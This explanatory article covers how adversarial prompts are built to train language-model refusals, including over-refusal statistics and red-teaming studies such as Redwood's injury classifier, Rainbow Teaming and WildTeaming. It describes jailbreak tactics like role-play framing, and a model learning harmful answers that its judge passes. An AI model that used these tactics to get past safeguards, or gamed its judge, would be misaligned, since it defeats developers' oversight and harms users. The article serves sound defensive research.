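# Generating adversarial training data for language model refusals

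## How refusals are trained and the two ways they fail

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants that answer users' prompts, and train them to refuse prompts that ask for harmful help. Developers want a model to refuse when someone asks for a nerve gas recipe, but to answer normally when a student asks why nerve gas stops people breathing. Models handle most such cases well. They fail on prompts whose wording makes a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful, so developers find or create such prompts and train on them. The resulting adversarial training data consists of prompts that the current model gets wrong, together with some signal of what it should have done.

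### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a non-technical guide, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The rest of the network uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end.

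The program usually picks each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Unless the program always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can get a refusal on the first try and a full answer on the second. A model therefore has a probability of refusing a given prompt, which researchers estimate by sending the prompt repeatedly. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) drew ten answers to each prompt in most of their tests and counted the refusals.

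### Three ways to train a refusal

After its initial training on a large share of the web, a language model only continues text in the style of the web. It learns both to answer and to refuse requests in later training. Developers have three main methods for this later training and often combine them.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, each training example is a prompt and the answer the model should give. The answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users type (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a model answered about 95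 percent of toxic prompts safely after training on examples of which about 5 percent were refusals.

Models that reason in writing before they answer need longer training examples that include the reasoning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI builds them. The developers attach the relevant safety rules to a prompt and have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, the judge, checks the answers against the rules and discards the unsafe ones. The developers then delete the rules from the prompt and train on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so the trained model has to supply the rules from memory.

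**Preference training.** Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. On a harmful prompt, the refusal is chosen and the compliant answer is rejected; on a harmless prompt, the marks are swapped. Lambert describes two ways to use these pairs. Developers can train a separate reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones, then adjust the language model to earn high scores. Or they can adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Either way, the model gets examples of what not to write, which supervised fine-tuning never provides.

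In **reinforcement learning with a judge**, each training example contains a prompt and a label, but no answer. The model samples several answers to the prompt, a judge scores each one by the criteria the label sets, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a pool of 12,000 prompts: 40 percent harmful, 30 percent borderline (harmless but alarming in appearance) and 30 percent general instructions. At each step they took 32 prompts and sampled 8 answers to each. An answer to a harmful prompt earned more reward when the judge gave it a lower probability of being harmful. An answer to any other prompt earned more when the judge gave it a lower probability of being a refusal. Training with this reward plus a term for helpfulness lowered the model's attack success rate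 from 28.7 percent to at most 3.3 percent. That rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, measured here on 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

Yuan and colleagues combine safety and helpfulness in a single reward. One score between 0 and 1 measures how well the answer follows the safety rules, another measures how helpful it is, and the reward is their product. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal gets little, but a refusal that offers the user a safe alternative can still score well.

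The weak part of this method is the judge. Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested their judge on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it passed 30 of them as safe with high confidence. It never confidently marked a safe answer as harmful. A model can learn during training to give the kind of harmful answers that the judge passes. This happened in one variant, where the researchers rounded the judge's probability to a yes or no, and the amount of harm that the judge confidently missed grew in both training runs.

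What a model learns from refusal training depends on the training method as well as the prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models with ordinary supervised examples, with supervised examples that include reasoning, and with a form of preference training. The reasoning examples produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three models. So a set of hard prompts that helps under one method may help less, or have a different effect, under another.

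### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A model can get a prompt wrong in two ways. Harmful compliance means giving the harmful help a prompt asks for. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless prompt. Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless test prompts a model refuses. The figures below are invented results for four models on a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Correct out of 200 |
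|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses any prompt with a word from a blacklist | 15 | 20 | 165 |
| Weighs what each prompt asks for | 4 | 3 | 193 |

The first model is useless, but it would rank highest, ahead of the fourth, if the test included only its harmful half, and the second model would rank highest if it included only the harmless half.

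Real training runs can end up close to the first row. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and they call the result a "blunt refusal machine". Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26 percent to 0.14 percent, but its refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, rose from 2 percent to 74 percent.

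Developers therefore publish both measures. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 percent of requests that broke its usage rules and refused 0.08 percent of benign ones. It reported both measures again for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. That September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on both when tested on difficult requests, including some from real use.

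Near-perfect scores like those for Opus 4.1 come from tests of single requests, though, and scores depend heavily on how hard the test prompts are. OpenAI tested its models on requests for help with cyberattacks written as jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 percent of them, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests measure different things, so their scores can't be compared directly, but current models still have a good deal of room to improve on jailbreaks like these.

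### Why ordinary training data leaves gaps

If the harmful half of a training set consists of questions like "How do I build a bomb?" and the harmless half consists of questions like "What goes well with salmon?", a model could get every example right by refusing any question that contains the word "bomb". Training would not correct this rule, because it makes no errors on the training set. The model would then refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous question that used only mild words.

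Early chat models did roughly this. Lambert recalls that a common test in 2023 was to ask how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. One model replied that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert cautions that training was not the only cause of such answers, because the instructions that companies place before the user's prompt also contributed.

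*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces how models learn to refuse harmless requests. Most of the material in a harmful training prompt is harmless. One prompt in the paper asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Offices, cabinets, documents and the phrase "explain the steps" are harmless, but each appears next to a refusal, so the model comes to associate them with refusing. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to keep only the harmless parts. One rewrite, for instance, asks how to get documents out of a cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 3.6 percent of these rewrites. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused 100 percent.

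Mixing harmless examples into the training data helped less than one might expect. With generic harmless instructions weighted at 0.8 and harmful examples at 0.2, the model still refused 71 percent of the rewrites, and even 45 percent of loose paraphrases that no longer mentioned details such as the cabinet. In a related run with about 22,000 generic harmless examples, the model refused 96 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude measure but can hardly explain a jump of that size. Adding many harmless examples does not fix the problem if none of them resembles the harmful ones.

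A single word can change whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues took 130 prompts that eight open models had all answered and added one unrelated harm-related word to the end of each. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Replacing one well-chosen word with a synonym cut those refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. In models where the drop was small, a single word explains very little of the over-refusal, so surface wording is one cause among several.

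Wording can also lead a model to answer when it should not. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model trained on refusals, two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

Building a training set can widen these gaps. A common way to get refusals for supervised fine-tuning is to instruct the model to refuse each harmful prompt and keep the attempts that succeed. López-Ávila and colleagues found that a single attempt failed on 8,009 prompts, a fifth of their pool. The standard recipe silently drops these prompts, which may well be the ones from which the model had most to learn. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the failures to 79.

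### Red-teaming and adversarial training

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer learns of a weakness before someone exploits it. The attacker may be a person or a program. Red-teaming produces a list of adversarial prompts, which are written or searched for because a particular model answers them wrongly. They include both jailbreaks and harmless questions that the model refuses.

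A developer can use that list as a test, or to improve the separate classifiers that many companies run alongside the model to catch what its refusals miss. OpenAI improved its classifiers for GPT-5.6 this way, using jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. In adversarial training, the developer uses the list to train the model itself. The developer attacks the current model, collects the prompts it gets wrong, attaches the right answer or the right scoring rule to each, trains the model on them together with ordinary harmless examples, and then attacks the new version. Attacking again matters because once the model handles the old prompts, further training on them improves it little, and its remaining mistakes lie elsewhere. Researchers write this process as a min-max problem, in which one side searches for the worst input and the other adjusts the model to handle it.

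Hard examples come from human writers, other language models and mathematical perturbation. Human writers are slow and expensive, but they know what people ask for and how they disguise it. Language models can write thousands of prompts an hour, but someone still has to check that the prompts labelled harmful really are harmful and that the prompts aren't all variations on one idea. Mathematical perturbation uses an algorithm to calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a wrong answer.

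Perturbation comes from work on image classifiers, where an algorithm can brighten a pixel slightly without anyone noticing. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed by such small amounts. An algorithm must either search through whole-token replacements or alter the embeddings, which are numbers and can change by any amount. However, an altered embedding may not match any text that a user could type.

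## What it means for a prompt to lie near the refusal boundary

Researchers often look for training prompts "near the refusal boundary", but they use the phrase for three different properties, and a prompt can have one without the others. A prompt lies near the policy boundary when the developer's rules barely settle whether the model should answer, or when people disagree about it. It lies near the model's refusal boundary when the trained model refuses it on some tries and answers it on others. It may also be a small edit away from a prompt with the opposite label, in which case the two form a boundary pair.

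### Disputed prompts, mixed answers and small edits

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree about harm. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from 0 (harmless) to 1 (unambiguously harmful). They kept 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the scale, and asked 100 people to rate all of them. The ratings varied most for prompts between 0.4 and 0.8, a range closer to the harmful end of the scale. One disputed prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

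These people judged by their own values. A developer's written rules might settle some of their disputes, but the rules leave plenty open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's published rules and asked whether certain answers complied with them. Any two of the models gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time. Overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompts forced a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

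Finding a model's refusal boundary takes repeated sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and drew 20 answers to each, at four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one kind of answer. Many of these were occasional slips, since only about 7 to 12 percent of prompts had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers in their most common category. The results also depend on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found mixed answers on 32 percent of prompts and another on 27 percent.

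Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests fell below that threshold of 16, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model's answers vary most where it is unclear what counts as harm. If so, the policy boundary and the model's refusal boundary would be in roughly the same place for copyright.

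Some researchers examine the model's internal vectors instead of sampling answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes harmless and harmful prompts as two clusters of these vectors and selects harmless prompts close to the border between them.

A boundary pair requires only two prompts and their labels, not a model. In the pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues built for political manipulation, both prompts name the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks the model to explain it and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade.

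A prompt can have one of these three properties without the other two. Suppose a user asks for a text message that poses as his grandmother's bank and asks for her PIN. Nobody would dispute that this is fraud, so the prompt is far from the policy boundary. If the model treats it as a routine writing task and complies on all 20 tries, the prompt is also far from the model's refusal boundary, because the model consistently complies when it should refuse. Yet a small edit would make the request harmless, such as asking for a message that warns his grandmother about texts posing as her bank. A developer who collected only disputed prompts, or only prompts with mixed answers, would miss this failure.

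The mismatch also appears in real tests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four large models on 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused "borderline" requests only 0.3 percent of the time, and requests in the next level up, "likely harmful", 57 percent of the time. The prompts that looked borderline to a person were therefore well within the range that the models answer.

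Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and concludes that models are rarely uncertain about whether to refuse. The design can't support that conclusion because each request came in only three wordings, with one answer to each, so the only possible refusal rates were 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent.

### Measuring refusal probability, and what it means for training

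The fraction of refusals among K sampled answers, or rollouts, is an estimate of the refusal probability p. The typical error of this estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/K. When the true p is one half, 10 rollouts usually give an estimate between about 0.2 and 0.8, which is too wide a range to be useful. With 64 rollouts, the range narrows to roughly 0.38 to 0.62. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, 64 rollouts will include no harmful answers slightly more than half the time.

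The value of p also determines how much reinforcement learning can gain from a prompt. Take a harmful prompt and a judge that gives a refusal a reward of 1 and a harmful answer a reward of 0. The average reward is p. A refusal has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A harmful answer has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

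p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², which peaks at ¼ when p is one half and falls to zero when all answers agree. The formula is the same for a harmless prompt, where the judge rewards answering.

Variance matters because GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers sampled from the same prompt. If every answer gets the same reward, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step.

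Now suppose the group is mixed and a share q of its answers are good. Each good answer gets a weight of 1 − q and each bad one a weight of −q. The step, averaged over the group, equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the direction that favours the good answers and the one that favours the bad answers. GRPO then divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), so the step is proportional to √(q(1 − q)).

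*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out this identity and uses it to explain two variants of the method. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives the related result that the variance of the reward limits the expected improvement from a training step. This limit is highest at a pass rate of one half.

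The table covers four values of p for a harmful prompt. The third column gives the chance that a group of 8 answers is unanimous, which is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Refusal probability p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 answers all agree | Push from one supervised refusal, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

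The last column applies to supervised fine-tuning, which behaves differently from reinforcement learning. In a simplified model, a single number x sets the refusal probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Reinforcement learning that raises the average reward pushes x upwards with a strength of p(1 − p). A supervised example of a refusal raises the logarithm of p instead, so it pushes x upwards with a strength of 1 − p, which is greatest where the model almost never refuses.

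The advice to train on prompts with p near one half makes sense for reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, but it doesn't apply to supervised training. The fraudulent bank message, with p = 0, provides no learning signal for reinforcement learning, yet it may be the most useful prompt in the set for supervised training if someone supplies the refusal.

Even in reinforcement learning, a large step is not necessarily useful. Many copyright requests would produce high variance on Llama 3.1 8B, but a developer might care more about a rarer failure on weapons. The variance falls to zero at the extremes only if the reward is pass or fail. With a graded reward, such as the judge's probabilities that Lee and colleagues used, eight refusals can still receive eight different scores.

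### Training on the prompts a model fails most often

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used repeated sampling to choose prompts for supervised training. They worked with two small open models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and drew 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Many of these place a harmful request inside a role-play or hypothetical story.

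Each model produced 64 rollouts per prompt. Three judge models labelled every rollout as harmful or not, and the majority vote set the final label. The researchers used three judges because each tends to make different mistakes on the long role-play prompts. The prompt's hardness score was the share of rollouts labelled harmful.

On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer, 5 always did, and the remaining 2,388 produced a mixture. Only the mixed prompts went into the training pool. Prompts that never produced a harmful answer were left out because there was nothing to correct. The training target for each prompt was one of the model's own safe rollouts, picked at random, so the 5 prompts that always failed had no possible target. The 3B model's pool contained 2,488 prompts.

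Most of the prompts that were hard in this sense were not near the model's refusal boundary, because the model usually handled them safely. Only 8 percent of the 8B pool and 11 percent of the 3B pool got a harmful answer on 40 to 60 percent of tries. Almost a third of the 8B pool got one on less than 5 percent of tries. Even in the hardest half of that pool, more than six in ten prompts got one on fewer than 40 percent of tries.

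The researchers also collected harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with the same role-play and personas. They sampled four answers to each prompt and kept the prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal, using that answer as the target. For the 8B model, this kept 91 percent of the prompts. The model had refused the other 9 percent all four times, so they were probably among its worst cases of over-refusal.

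Gupta and colleagues then trained each model on five sets. One set contained the hardest half of the pool and another contained a random half. Two more sets each alternated one of these halves, prompt for prompt, with jailbreak-styled harmless prompts. The control set contained only ordinary harmless prompts. Each harmful prompt had the same target answer in every set that included it, so the hardest and random halves differed only in their choice of prompts. The table shows the results on test prompts, in percent.

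| Training set | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Jailbreak-styled harmless refused, 8B | Jailbreak-styled harmless refused, 3B | Plain harmless refused, 8B | Plain harmless refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 11.8 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 1.1 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 55.1 |
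| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 3.4 | 49.0 | 66.2 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 6.8 | 30.0 | 52.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |

Training on the harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. They also refused a third to a half of plain harmless questions. Fine-tuning on the control set raised refusals far less, so fine-tuning itself did not cause this.

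Adding the jailbreak-styled harmless prompts undid much of the damage but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points. It did not fully restore the original models' behaviour. After mixed training, the 3B model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in jailbreak style, compared with 14 percent for the original model.

Choosing the hardest prompts made less difference than adding the harmless ones. In the mixed sets, the hardest half gave an attack success rate about 3 points lower than the random half, but the refusal rate on jailbreak-styled harmless prompts was 14 to 19 points higher. The researchers suggest that the random half teaches a finer distinction because it includes milder jailbreaks. A developer might reasonably prefer the random half, since the hardest half improved safety only slightly and caused much more over-refusal.

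The evidence comes from one family of small models, apparently with a single training run for each set, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise. Training the 3B model on the control set, which contained no harmful prompts, still cut the attack success rate from 20.1 to 11.8 percent. No set consisted only of prompts near the model's refusal boundary, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have worked better than the hardest ones.

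### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In an earlier project, people wrote the hard examples. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to use adversarial training to build a system that would practically never fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used the deliberately simple task of continuing a story without anyone in it being injured as a stand-in for avoiding a catastrophe.

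A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, which meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. If the probability was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, about a tenth of which contained a new injury. Then they attacked it in three rounds and added the results to the training data:

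- Contractors wrote excerpts by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit an excerpt if they believed it described an injury and the score was below 5 percent.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful excerpts, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still passed. People then labelled these again, because a paraphrase can lose the injury. Only 21 percent of the paraphrases in the training set counted as injurious.
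- Contractors took excerpts that described injuries and rewrote them with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. The other offered plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

Contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier with the tools and 20 minutes without them. Adversarial training roughly doubled these times for the final classifier, to 26 minutes with the tools and 44 without, though the last figure is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 31 to 67 minutes).

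The researchers could not measure any improvement on ordinary stories. The original classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in the test, which left almost no room for adversarial training to show a benefit. The final classifier also missed two.

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the project, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools and produced an excerpt in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the excerpt a 0.10 percent probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold that the system used in practice.

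The team traced this partly to its instructions to contractors, which were to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the excerpt injurious. The easiest way was to make the injury faint or ambiguous. In one excerpt that beat the final classifier, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies only that he has died. Labellers often disagreed with the writers and found an injury in just 46 percent of the hand-written excerpts used for training. The classifier never trained on blatant injuries that it had missed, so its failure on the exploding eyes is not surprising.

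The contractors' excerpts thus lay near the policy boundary, where readers could disagree about the label. They were not near the classifier's own boundary, because writers could submit an excerpt only once the classifier was at least 95 percent sure it was safe. The most useful additions would have been excerpts that the classifier confidently passed but whose label no reader could dispute, equivalent to the bank message that the model always writes.

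In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler said that the definition of injury had been too broad. He wished the team had tested against a narrow definition of clear injuries and trained on a wider one, so that the ambiguous cases would serve as a safety margin. The team also tried to find examples near the classifier's boundary by choosing excerpts on which several versions of the classifier disagreed. This made better use of the labels, but the gain was too small to include in the paper.

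A second problem was the classifier, which was small (304 million parameters) and failed to learn from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written. At a threshold of 50 percent, it passed more than 99 percent of the held-out rewrites, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. The team also suspected that some of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning the contractors' habits. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and they had little reason to look for new ones because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites.

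The project is therefore weak evidence against training on borderline examples, since a larger model might have learned from them. It also provides little evidence about over-refusal, because the story system could discard about a quarter of harmless sentences and draw replacements with almost no loss in quality, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless prompts would be a failure. A refusing model must also recognise a harmful request before writing the answer, whereas Redwood's classifier read the finished sentence. The results apply more directly to the separate classifiers that companies run alongside their chat models.

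The problem with the contractors' incentives also affects refusals, because it arises before any model trains on the data. If a developer pays people for every prompt that gets past a model's refusals, they can earn money fastest by finding requests whose harm is debatable. Redwood's team proposed rewarding writers for how blatant a failure is, and retraining the model after every small batch so that the same tricks don't keep working.

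## Language models that write adversarial prompts for training

Because human writers are slow, developers often use one language model, the attacker, to write adversarial prompts for another, the defender. This makes attacks easy to produce, but the incentive problem that Redwood ran into remains, because what an attacker writes depends on the score its developers train it to raise.

### From a seed goal to a retrained defender

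Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model writes test questions, a second answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Developers who want training data add several steps, each of which can introduce errors.

The process starts with a seed goal, which is a short description of a harm, such as help with a fraudulent bank message. If the list of goals omits a kind of harm, the training data will probably omit it too. The wording of the seeds also matters. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks made by rewriting seeds tend to stay close to them in meaning.

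The attacker model turns the goal into a full prompt, for instance by placing the request inside a story. In doing so, it may drop the harmful part of the request. It may also refuse to write the prompt, since many attackers are safety-trained models themselves. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) had to reject attacks that opened with a stock refusal.

Next, the defender answers, preferably several times, because a single answer can miss a prompt that works only sometimes.

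A judge then labels the answer, and its errors matter more as the defender improves and gives fewer harmful answers. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 answers are harmful, the judge flags 4,500 correctly and 150 wrongly, so about 3 percent of the apparent successes are false. If only 200 are harmful, it flags 180 correctly and 294 wrongly, so 62 percent of the apparent successes are false.

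Developers also filter out duplicates, usually by comparing embeddings of whole prompts. The similarity cut-off is a convention and varies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counts two attacks as different if their similarity is below 0.75, while Tava counts them as near-duplicates only above 0.95. Paraphrases of a single template can pass such a filter. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds that embedding distance depends partly on the harm requested, so the same trick can be mistaken for two different ones when it is applied to fraud and to weapons.

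Each remaining prompt needs a target answer. If an earlier step made the prompt harmless, a target refusal will teach the defender to over-refuse. The refusal may also be faulty. WildTeaming found responses in a public training collection that began by refusing and then complied, so it removed all the refusals from that collection.

Finally, the developer retrains the defender on the new examples and attacks it again.

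### Why an attacker repeats one trick

Perez and colleagues compared four attackers that wrote questions meant to draw offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. The simplest, a model with a one-line prompt and no further training, wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7 percent drew offensive replies. Adding some of the successful questions to the prompt as examples raised the success rate with little loss of variety. Fine-tuning the attacker on its past successes raised the rate by a similar amount but reduced variety.

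The fourth attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot. More than 40 percent of its questions drew one, but 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible". Training had favored asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew an offensive reply.

A simple formula explains this. Let s(x) be the chance that prompt x succeeds and π(x) the probability that the attacker writes it. If each success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

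J = Σ π(x) s(x).

If an attacker model gets a reward of 1 for each prompt that succeeds and 0 for each that fails, its average reward is the average of its prompts' success rates, weighted by how often it writes each prompt. This average is highest only when the attacker always writes the most successful prompt, or one that ties with it. For example, if three tricks succeed 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time, using them equally gives an average reward of 0.5, while using only the first gives 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the attacker towards the first trick, though a developer would want training examples of all three.

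Adding a diversity term, such as λH(π), changes the optimum. Here H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x) is the entropy, which is zero if the attacker always writes the same prompt and highest if it writes all prompts equally often. With this term, the best attacker uses each trick in proportion to e^(s/λ). The table gives the results for the three tricks.

| Weight on diversity, λ | Share of each trick | Average success |
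|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 56% |
| 1 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 51% |

Perez and colleagues used a related term that penalised the attacker for drifting away from its original behaviour. The attacker's prompts collapsed onto the word "invisible" at the weakest penalty tested.

Attacks can still become less varied during training, even with newer models and methods. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while also training the defender. Over 24 attacker updates, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent in the three runs. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 37 to 39 percent. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14 percent of successes early in training to 63 percent late in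 training.

Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from the attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss to about 30 percent. Fiction and hypotheticals accounted for 79 percent of the final successes in one run but only 32 percent in another. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the defender delays the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it.

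Several groups have tried to reward variety directly. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker on many generated goals, each with its own criteria for success, and rewarded attacks that differed from earlier ones. But *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones can lose its effect as training continues. In *PIPETTE* (2026), which covers malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, attackers earned their diversity reward by rewording a few strategies.

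*PIPETTE* addresses this by keeping a running dictionary of known strategies and rewarding attacks that the dictionary doesn't cover. *CoFiBreak* similarly rewards coverage of a list of strategies, and its attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternative. But *CoFiBreak*'s list is fixed, so finding a strategy outside it doesn't increase the coverage reward.

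### Archives and borrowed tactics

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, build variety into the search instead of the reward. Their program keeps an archive of prompts in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
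2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's harm and style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the rewrite to the defender, and have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt received.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

After 2,000 repetitions, about 92 percent of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 and Llama 3 obtained harmful answers. The third step was essential for variety. Without it, the success rate rose to 99 percent, but a standard measure of shared wording almost doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search copied effective prompts into many differently labelled cells.

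The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,200 of these prompts, with refusals written by a larger model. The attack success rate on prompts from archives held out of training fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. When they ran the full search again on the new model, the success rate was 39 percent. This last figure is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could still find, because the 0.3 percent figure measures how well the model had learned to handle this collection of attacks.

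People still had to choose the ten attack styles. *WildTeaming at Scale* takes its tactics from users instead. The researchers collected about 16,850 harmful prompts from public logs of real chats, keeping those that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of the prompts and wrote down 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for these and any new ones in the full set. GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct ones. One of these is blaming the model in advance for failing to comply.

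A model writes each attack by applying a few randomly chosen tactics to a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then discard attacks that have strayed from the request or no longer carry much risk. The attacking model needs no training, and the variety comes from tactics that people invented.

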